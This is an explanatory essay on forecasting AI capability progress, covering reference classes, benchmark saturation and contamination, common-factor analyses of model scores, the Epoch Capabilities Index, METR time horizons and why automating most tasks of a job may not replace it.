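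### Shared code and the pace of crossings

The table places the main systems in the four-way scheme.

| System | Shared code | Shared settings | Shared weights | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes, except exploration noise | No | No |
| MuZero | Yes | Within Atari, but not between Atari and board games | No | No |
| Agent57 | Yes | Yes, with automatic tuning | No | No |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
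| Gato | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong on a similar robot task, mixed elsewhere |
| *NitroGen* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate on unseen games |
| *π0.7* | Yes | Yes | Yes | To robots new to the task |

Once a suitable algorithm exists, the time it takes to cross a domain has roughly two parts:

Tᵢ = Hᵢ + Eᵢ / Rᵢ

Hᵢ is the time people spend adapting the system to domain i. Eᵢ is the amount of experience the system needs there, and Rᵢ is how fast the domain can supply it. Shared code and settings mainly reduce H. AlphaZero replaced decades of chess programmers' work with the rules and a description of the board, and DreamerV3 needed no tuning for Minecraft. But the domains can still differ enormously in E and R.

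The time between an algorithm's successes in different games depends heavily on how fast it gets experience. Agent57 needed fewer than 5 billion frames to reach human level on most Atari games, but 78 billion on Skiing, the last one. If it processed frames as fast as MuZero did, 5 billion would take 3 hours and 78 billion would take 47 hours, a gap of less than two days. With the same code and settings, but only one console running at normal speed, the same amounts of experience would take 2.6 years and 41 years, a gap of almost four decades.

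Better shared algorithms can narrow such gaps by reducing E in every domain. If the 200-fold saving on Atari applied evenly to all the games, the gap on a single console would fall from almost four decades to about ten weeks. Shared code can speed up many crossings this way, but only if the algorithm itself improves.

Transfer would matter most where R is low and hard to raise, as with clinical trials or machines that move at ordinary speed. Gato's block stacking shows a large reduction in E, because Gato learned to stack a blue block on a green one from three hours of demonstrations, which were not enough for an untrained network. But Gato had already trained on the similar task of stacking red on blue. On Boxing, which looked unlike the rest of its training data, Gato would have done better without its earlier training.

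## Whether foundation models changed the reference class

Gato and the newer game agents share weights across many tasks, but nearly all of those tasks are games or exercises for robots. A large language model uses one set of weights for law, medicine, programming and mathematics. It is a *foundation model*, which developers train once on broad data and then apply to many tasks. On at least one very hard test, foundation models have gone from failing most questions to answering almost all of them in little more than a year. Forecasters of the pace of general AI therefore have to decide whether chess and Go still belong in the reference class.

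This is a case of the *reference-class problem*. The nineteen-year-old driver in the insurance example might also be a nurse, drive a small car and have a clean record, and drivers of each kind have their own crash rate. Drivers who share all these traits resemble her most closely, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate.

AI forecasters face the same difficulty and have far less data. If AI reaches beginner level at a new task in January 2027, the forecast for when it will reach expert level depends on which past cases the task resembles.

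| Reference class | Time taken | Forecast for expert level |
|---|---|---|
| Board games (median of chess, draughts and Go) | 38 years | 2065 |
| Image labelling (ImageNet) | 3 years | 2030 |
| Language-model tests (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 14 months | March 2028 |

A forecaster who thinks the three classes equally likely to apply gets an average of 14 years and a median of three. If she raises the probability of the board-game class to just over a half, the median rises to 38 years. The choice of class therefore matters much more than whether draughts took 33 years or 38.

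### One model for many fields

The argument for a new reference class starts from the fact that a language model picks up much of its knowledge of every field in the same training run. Its developers then release it as one system, so users get improvements in many fields on the same day. By contrast, little of the chess knowledge that people wrote into programs by hand helped with translation or medical images.

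OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reading string-quartet scores (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Scientific work on a computer (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Working out what compiled software does (SRE-Bench) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
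| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Health questions (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Life sciences (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Astra was ahead on every capability test for which OpenAI gave both scores. The gains were very uneven, and a company chooses which results to announce. Still, Deep Blue's developers couldn't have published such a table, because their program only played chess. A model that improves in many fields at once should shorten the time between AI overtaking humans in one field and in the next.

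### The scores on two hard tests

The 14-month figure in the first table comes from FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the benchmark as 50 research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote and that can take experts weeks to solve. Two are public, and Epoch AI scored models on the other 48. At the launch in July 2025, the best models solved about 5% of them. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market, recorded 6.25% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of the 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%.

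Epoch AI then revised the test. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, so 19 of the original 50 had faults. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored roughly 35% on the old set and about 72.5% on the new one. Because models' scores rose while their rankings stayed similar, it concludes that correct answers on the old set had been marked wrong.

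That explanation probably accounts for most of the jump. A score of 35% is 17 problems out of 48. If none of the faulty problems were public, 29 of the 48 were sound, and GPT-5.5 solved at most 17 of those, or 59%. If it solved the corrected problems at the same rate, it would have scored at most 59% on the new set. The rest of the jump means that either the corrected problems were easier than the others or something else about the test changed.

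Astra solved 40 of the new set's 41 private problems, or 97.6%. Comparing this with the launch score slightly exaggerates the rise. If o4-mini's three successes were all on sound problems, it solved about 10% of those, so a fairer comparison might be 10% to 98%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the models.

Scores have risen more slowly on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a large set of expert-level academic questions. The best score on its text-only questions went from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026. With tools such as web search, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra scored 57.2%, although Astra had led Fable by ten points on Tier 4.

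Test conditions also affect these numbers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's own results for earlier models may have differed from Epoch AI's because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computation or different problems. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a larger difference on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, where Astra scored 99.9% with software designed by OpenAI and 62.7% with neutral software.

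### Benchmark lifetime and crossing time

The 14 months are a *benchmark lifetime*, the time from a test's launch to its saturation, when the best scores are too close to the maximum to be informative. A crossing time covers the whole human range. A benchmark launched late in a crossing has a short lifetime even if the crossing is slow.

Chess ratings show how large the difference can be. Suppose the best program gains 43 Elo points a year, roughly the historical rate, and the benchmark is a match against a champion rated 2851, Kasparov's peak rating. The benchmark's lifetime ends when the program's expected score reaches 50%.

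| Program's rating at launch | Expected score at launch | Benchmark lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 800 (beginner) | Under 0.001% | 48 years |
| 1800 (strong club player) | 0.2% | 24 years |
| 2469 | 10% | 9 years |
| 2660 | 25% | 4 years |

The program improves at the same pace in every row. The lifetime falls from 48 years to four only because the test starts later.

Something similar happened in real chess. Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in February 1996, scoring two points out of six, and won the rematch in May 1997. If "beat the world champion" had been announced as a new benchmark after the first match, it would have lasted 15 months. AI Impacts estimates that computers took about 49 years to cross the whole range of human skill at chess.

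Tier 4 was a late benchmark of this kind, since its problems can take experts weeks. The crossing in mathematics has to be timed from a much easier benchmark. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, many of which language models still got wrong. Astra's result on Tier 4 came about five years later, a span more than four times the lifetime of Tier 4.

Even five years may be too short for a fair comparison with chess. AI Impacts measured chess progress from a 1957 program that had very little in common with the one that passed the human record. The equivalent in mathematics might be STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote at MIT in 1964 to solve school algebra problems stated in simple English. Measured from STUDENT, mathematics took 62 years, longer than any of the board games. If AI Impacts had instead started from AlphaZero's method and hardware, chess would have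 taken hours.

Much of the contrast between slow board games and fast language models thus comes from measuring from the first program in one case and from the current method in the other. The better starting point depends on what is being forecast. Where foundation models already do reasonably well, the method exists, so five years is the more relevant figure. If a field needs a method that nobody has invented, the forecast should include the wait for it, and the long record in chess includes such waits.

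### Tests that models have to fail first

Benchmark makers often require that current models score low on a test before they release it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, explains that models had passed 90% on popular older tests, which were no longer useful for comparing them. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for questions that the most advanced models could not answer correctly, according to *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru.

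Selecting questions this way hides what models can already do. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions experts submit, and the organisers keep only the ones it gets wrong. Its score on those starts at around zero. It would probably gain a few points on a second attempt through luck alone, and a slightly better successor could gain many.

The next mathematics test followed soon after Tier 4. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, picked 68 conjectures from a list of 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Astra solved two of them, or 3%, with a budget of $300 per problem. Its scores of 98% and 3% differ because the first test uses problems whose writers know the answers, while the second uses problems that mathematicians haven't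 solved. A human expert would have no better record on the second test, so a low score there doesn't place Astra below the best mathematicians.

Rising scores can also reflect reliability more than new ability. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model, although no single model could reliably solve that many. On Tier 4, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found that GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems when it had ten attempts at each. By then, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once. Part of the later progress may have come from solving those same 20 every time. That is valuable in practice, but it makes new skill seem to arrive more suddenly than it did.

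### Leaked answers and targeted training

A model may also have already seen a test's answers. OpenAI worried that this might have happened with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may also have been harder, so leaked answers may not explain the whole drop. The new version still shows progress between the two models, with Astra scoring about seven times as high as Sol.

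Keeping problems private doesn't always prevent this. Epoch AI's first analysis suggested that GPT-5.4 had shortened its work on one Tier 4 problem by using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes an earlier case, in which an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems and later helped write *FrontierMath Erdős*, replied that the model had found published solutions he had missed. Finding an obscure proof is useful, but a forecaster who counts it as proving a theorem will date the crossing too early.

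Test developers try to limit the problem. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes how the organisers removed easily searchable questions before fixing the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025. They also kept a private set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones, it has probably learned the exam instead of the subject. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) accuses AI developers of this, "cramming for the exam" to climb the leaderboards.

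The claim that foundation models need no engineering for each field has become harder to defend. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's skill at office work to "targeted training for professional environments". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says OpenAI trained the model to follow professional conventions for documents in law, sales, finance and accounting. OpenAI also built a separate configuration for lawyers, which scored higher than the standard model on a test of legal assignments.

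This looks more like the old way of building AI, in which people worked on one field after another. But developers now start from a model that can already read contracts and accounts, and a single release can improve its performance in several professions. Adapting a system to a field takes people much less time than it used to, though it still takes some. Progress may still come later in fields that developers have little commercial reason to target.

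### Language models at chess

Chess is a difficult case for the view that broad training improves every skill together. Language models were trained on enormous numbers of chess games and books about chess, yet for years most of them played badly. In 2023 one OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at about the level of a good club player, but many of the chat models that followed were much weaker and often tried illegal moves. In June 2025 the engineer Robert Caruso reported that ChatGPT had lost to a 1979 chess program for the Atari 2600 after confusing its pieces and losing track of the board. One informal game is weak evidence of ChatGPT's playing strength, but it is remarkable that this result was possible 28 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

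General models struggled at chess because of their training, not their network design. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a transformer specifically for chess, using ten million games that Stockfish had annotated, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games without searching ahead. General models had learned a lot about openings and famous games, but ordinary text gives little practice in keeping track of 32 pieces for sixty moves.

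A defender of the new class can reply that a language model doesn't need to play chess well if it can run Stockfish. That is a good reply for chess, arithmetic and other tasks that older software already does well. But many jobs have no such program, so the model has to supply the skill itself, and the chess record suggests that training on broad text may not be enough for that.

### Mathematical proofs from late 2026

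Famous open problems avoid two weaknesses of benchmarks. Nobody chose them for being just beyond current models, and models can't have memorised their solutions, because none exist yet. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is probably the best known.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a related result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a joint statement, which ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis,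 and several separate programs had checked the proof.

That is strong evidence that the proof is correct, but the main evidence for how much of the work Claude did is Alpöge's own account. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version of the hypothesis, but the joint statement covers only the classical one.

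In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the company had written it out fully in Lean. In November, HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* still described the Riemann proof as apparently correct but not fully vetted.

The Riemann proof makes it hard to argue that language models only do well on tests their developers have prepared for. Progress at the top of the human range in mathematics has been fast by any measure. But mathematics was unusually well prepared. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean in 2013, and people then spent years building a library of definitions and theorems that computers could check. Few other fields have a comparable library. The proof is also one widely publicized success, while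 failures on other famous problems attract little notice. A fixed list of problems such as Adamczewski and Bloom's is a better guide to how often AI succeeds, although $300 per problem may be far less than Anthropic spent on the Riemann proof.

### Observations that would separate the classes

Researchers could test the two classes by choosing the fields before anyone knows how quickly AI will master them. They might draw thirty kinds of work at random and write tests for each that range from beginner level to the level of the best human, with new questions every year. They would also need developers to disclose which of those fields they had trained for, which is probably the hardest part to arrange.

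The board-game record would be a poor base rate for anything a foundation model can attempt if AI went from beginner to expert level within about five years in fields that no developer had targeted, and did so in most of them at around the same time. The old reference class would fit better if AI stayed near beginner level in untargeted fields, as language models did in chess, until a team built the data, simulator or scoring that each field needed. AI could then start to improve in different fields decades apart, even if it reached expert level quickly in each one.

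AI could also overtake humans quickly in fields where a computer can check the work and slowly elsewhere. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on measures made up mostly of mathematics and programming, which leaves this possibility open. If so, forecasters would do better to group past cases by how easily a machine can practise and be scored than by whether the machine is a foundation model. Formal mathematics would be in the same class as Go, while management would be in a class where AI has overtaken humans in almost no fields.

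## Whether AI's skills rise together

GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on every capability test for which OpenAI published scores for both, but that compares only two models from one company. Researchers test whether AI's skills generally rise together by comparing the scores of dozens or hundreds of models, using methods that psychologists developed for people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains this. AI models may have a similar *common factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in their scores. That would seem to make AI more likely to overtake humans in many domains at about the same time.

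### Testing for a common factor

The researcher starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. She rescales every column to have the same average and the same spread, then calculates how strongly each pair of columns correlates. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. The share of the total variance that this first component accounts for measures how strong the common factor is. If all K benchmarks correlate with each other at r, the share is

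share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of five benchmarks has the same correlation, the first principal component accounts for 20% of the variance when that correlation is zero, 60% when it is 0.5, and 92% when it is 0.9. In people's test scores, it typically accounts for 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). *Factor analysis* is a related method that also allows for measurement error in each test.

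Several research groups have applied these methods to language models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues did so early, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, sorted their benchmarks into four broad abilities and looked for a general factor behind them. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto had the more practical aim of predicting how future models would do on new tasks without training a series of models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, but only 19 of them had results on all five of his main benchmarks.

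| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor with 66% of the variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | About 100 | Standard benchmarks | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
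| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component 90% |

Burnell and colleagues concluded that language models have three distinct abilities rather than one. This is compatible with the other results, because models that reason well may also tend to comprehend well, which would produce a general factor behind the three. The common factor looks stronger in language models than in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this may be partly because their benchmarks were more alike than the tests psychologists give to people. They declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence" because they think that should also involve spatial ability.

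### Why the correlations are so high

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone can produce a strong common factor. Suppose five skills are unrelated, but developers improve each by 10 points a year. Scores vary randomly around this trend, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Across models released evenly over six years, any two skills correlate at 0.92, and the first component accounts for 94% of the variance. Across models from a single year, the correlation is 0.25, and the first component accounts for 40%.

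Krakauer acknowledged this problem and analysed shorter periods separately, using four benchmarks. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component still accounted for 92%, so release dates can't be the whole explanation. But the eight included both GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 70B, the weakest model in his main sample, which took far less computation to train than GPT-4. Differences in scale could have produced the correlation instead.

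Among models released from September 2024 onwards, the share of variance explained by the first component fell to 64%. Krakauer suggests that models were starting to specialise, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling facts. This is very weak evidence, because the group contained only four models. Their scores can vary along at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. The best models were also close to full marks on some of the tests by then, so the remaining differences between their scores on those tests were mostly noise.

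Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested the role of scale more directly, using a public leaderboard of language models. He argues that a model's size predicts its scores so well that the common factor mostly measures size, and he criticises Ruan and colleagues' components for the same reason. In his own statistical model, size influences several separate capabilities, which then influence the benchmark scores. The dominant factor disappeared when he accounted for size in this way. His statistical model also fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method.

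This criticism matters less to a forecaster while developers rely on scale. If larger models are better at everything, building them will raise many skills at once, whether or not a single ability lies behind those skills. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of similar models, capability rises steadily with each tenfold increase in training computation. But if the correlation comes from scale, it gives little reason to expect that training a model to do better at mathematics will also make it better at law. Skills could therefore stop rising together if developers switch to training that targets particular ones.

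The choice of tests is a bigger problem. If eight of ten tests correlate with each other at 0.9 and the other two measure skills unrelated to anything else, the first component still accounts for 73% of the variance. A researcher can detect this by checking how strongly each test correlates with the common factor, and in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* all ten correlated strongly. But this check can't cover skills that nobody tested. Most benchmarks cover text, mathematics and code, so the studies can't show whether skills such as nursing or managing people belong to the same group.

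Correlations also don't measure speed. If every new model gains ten points on one test and one point on another, scores on the two tests correlate perfectly. The rescaling at the start of the analysis removes this difference in gains. To compare rates of progress, researchers need a common scale for tests of different difficulty.

### The Rosetta Stone method

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

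score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the *logistic curve*, which is S-shaped and turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The Elo formula in chess has the same shape, and here the benchmark takes the place of the opponent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

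This makes it possible to compare models never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1.

- Model A scores 50% on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty.
- Model B scores 88% on X and 50% on Y. A score of 88% requires a lead of 20 points, since σ(0.1 × 20) = 0.88. So both B and benchmark Y are 20 points above A.
- Model C scores 88% on Y, so it is 20 points above B and 40 points above A. The formula predicts that C would score 98% on X.

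In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance, and the scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, which is the point in dispute. Ho and colleagues agree that this isn't strictly true but find that it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions account for about 81% of the variation. Their capability numbers also account for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so this comparison tests the numbers on a kind of work that the benchmarks already cover.

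The prediction errors also have a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one about identifying places from images. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had earlier found the same profile as a second component, strong at code but weak at vision and mathematics, and called it "Claudiness".

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a regularly updated ranking of models. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows why a common scale is necessary by comparing WeirdML with ARC-AGI, an earlier set of puzzles in the same series as ARC-AGI-2. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 points.

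| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | Expected score at ECI 150 | ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | About 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | About 13 |

The same ten-point improvement adds 20 percentage points on the test of machine-learning problems and 47 on the test of abstract puzzles. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that models were improving more than twice as fast at the puzzles.

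According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. When the index launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months.

Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of its method on 4 November 2026, according to its *Publications*. Before then, it looked for the single best value for each model and estimated the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on resampled scores. The Bayesian version keeps the logistic formula but starts with a wide range of possible values for each capability and difficulty, then uses the scores to work out how probable each value is. A model's published ECI is the average of its possible values, with a range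 that has a 90% chance of containing the right one if the method's assumptions hold. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less influence.

The revision shows more clearly how certain the ranking is, but it still gives each model only one capability score. A rising ECI therefore doesn't show that all of a model's skills are rising. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to judge whether skills rise together, because the calculation makes every index rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

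These indexes are better for comparing individual models' strengths. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167. At a rate of 14 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores equals about five months of progress. So developers specialise, but the differences among the skills these benchmarks measure are small compared with the decades between AI overtaking humans at one board game and at another.

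### Time horizons in different domains

In 2025 METR compared rates of progress directly. Its time horizon had covered mainly software tasks, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other domains, using nine existing benchmarks. The method assumes that a model's chance of completing a task depends on how long the task takes a skilled person:

p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × log₂(h / t))

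Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon and c is the chance of guessing the right answer. The slope β determines how much harder longer tasks are. With no guessing and METR's typical β of 0.6, a model succeeds at 50% of tasks whose length equals its horizon, 35% of tasks twice that long and 14% of tasks eight times that long.

| Domain | Time horizon by mid-2025 | Doubling time |
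|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics contests and science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable, as METR used a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful, because longer videos were hardly any harder | None |

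AI's horizon in computer use was shorter than in other domains, while its horizon in self-driving grew more slowly. A horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. If both horizons keep doubling every four months, the delay stays at about two years. But if one doubles every four months and the other every 20, the first grows 512-fold in three years and the second only about 3.5-fold, so the delay keeps growing.

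METR found no domain where growth in AI's time horizon was clearly slower than exponential. That supports the idea that many skills improve together, but the evidence is limited outside software and academic questions. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, so METR had to estimate them. For some, it also had only an overall score per model and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer (β). On OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, its developers had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so the short time horizon there may partly reflect poor tools.

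A deeper problem is that people tend to build benchmarks for skills that AI is about to learn, a possibility METR itself raises. A skill on which AI made no progress for years would probably not have a popular benchmark with a long list of scores. METR also notes that its domains leave out most of what nurses and managers do. So the survey is decent evidence that progress in 2025 extended well beyond software, but poor evidence that all important skills were improving.

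### Parallel progress and jaggedness

Even if AI improved at every task at the same rate, it could overtake humans at some tasks years before others, because people are much better at some than at others. *Jaggedness* is how much an AI's skill relative to humans varies across tasks. A model can score similarly on two tests and still be jagged if one score is far above the best human's and the other is below a beginner's.

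Suppose that AI's scores on two skills rise along parallel lines, by 10 points a year.

| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score in year 0 | 50 | 40 |
| AI's gain per year | 10 | 10 |
| Human beginner | 60 | 80 |
| Best human | 80 | 120 |
| AI reaches beginner level | Year 1 | Year 4 |
| AI reaches the level of the best human | Year 3 | Year 8 |

The two skills correlate perfectly, so a single common factor accounts for all the variance. Yet AI overtakes the best humans in skill A a year before it reaches beginner level in skill B, and five years before it overtakes the best humans in B. Crossing the human range takes twice as long in B because the range is twice as wide.

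In general, if AI starts at a score a and gains r points a year, it reaches the best human's score h after

t = (h − a) / r

years. The gap between two crossings depends on how far AI starts below the best human in each skill, divided by the rate they share. In the sum model of general capability, this gap can matter more than the speed of each crossing, but factor studies measure neither distance.

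The ECI can't measure these distances either, because it compares models only with other models, as Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains. Adding people to the scale is hard because no single ranking of difficulty fits both people and models. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI's puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

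*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities instead of one for each model and each group of people, from average humans to committees of experts. Only three of the abilities allow a comparison between people and current models, because the fourth comes from older question-answering tests that nobody has run on the newest models.

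| Ability | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast from the recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already past all of them |
| Agentic work (long tasks with many steps) | About level with a skilled generalist | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Above average humans but below experts | Level with an expert in the field by spring 2027, past the top performers by mid-2028 |

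The dates are very uncertain. Only 6% of the table of scores was filled, so the developers had to make assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of ten runs of the calculation placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below average humans on abstract puzzles but were about to pass every group on agentic work. The human scores for agentic work come from only a handful of measurements.

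AI's lead in science also covers less than the word "science" suggests. Even people with a relevant doctorate scored only 43% on one of the chemistry tests, against 81% for the best model, because the test depends on knowing facts from across the whole field, and few chemists would need to know all of them to do good research. Still, every model on the science axis since 2023 scored above the human groups, while experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles in August 2026. On these estimates, the two crossings are already more than two and a half years apart, even though models improved at both skills in that time.

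## Why passing many tests may not add up to doing the job

An architect has to know building regulations, use drawing software, keep dozens of plans consistent and work out what a client really wants. AI could overtake architects at these skills one after another and still be unable to replace an architect until it had mastered the last skill. A *bottleneck* is a component that limits the whole however good the other components become. Bottlenecks could delay AI's effect on work until long after AI does well on most tests.

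### Why automating 90% of a job gives at most ten times the output

Suppose a job takes 40 hours a week and AI makes 36 of them instant. The other four hours take as long as before, so the worker can do ten weeks' work in one week, but no more than that. If AI makes a share f of the job s times faster, the worker's output is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. When f is 90%, doing that part ten times faster multiplies output by 5.3, and doing it 100 times faster multiplies output by 9.2. Speeding up the automated tasks further adds little. Shrinking the remaining 10% adds much more, as shown by an example in which AI takes over another tenth of the job each year and does its share instantly.

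| Year | Share of the job that is instant | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 50% | 2 times |
| 8 | 80% | 5 times |
| 9 | 90% | 10 times |
| 10 | 100% | Human time no longer limits it |

Output only doubles in the first five years, then rises fivefold in the next four. The economist Philip Trammell has a similar theory. According to *New AI Economics Brief Issue 1*, he looks at whole streams of work and concludes that automation may arrive later but faster than people expect.

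Economists call these *weak-link* models. A well-known example is Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI. They argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve could limit economic growth even after machines do most of the others.

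A bottleneck limits output less when people can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. A drug company might get by with less expert judgement if it could cheaply simulate thousands of molecules, but a barrister can't replace an hour in court with a thousand extra drafts. Growth models often represent this with the generalised mean that Fourati used for skill scores. An exponent of −1 gives the formula above, with its tenfold limit. With an exponent of zero there is no limit, and making 90% of the work 100 times faster multiplies output by 63.

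The tenfold figure also assumes that nobody has to check the AI's work. If the worker spends nine hours a week checking and correcting work that used to take 36 hours, the job takes 13 hours and output rises only about threefold.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on whole paid projects. The test uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, including product designs, floor plans, animations and data analyses. Half had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

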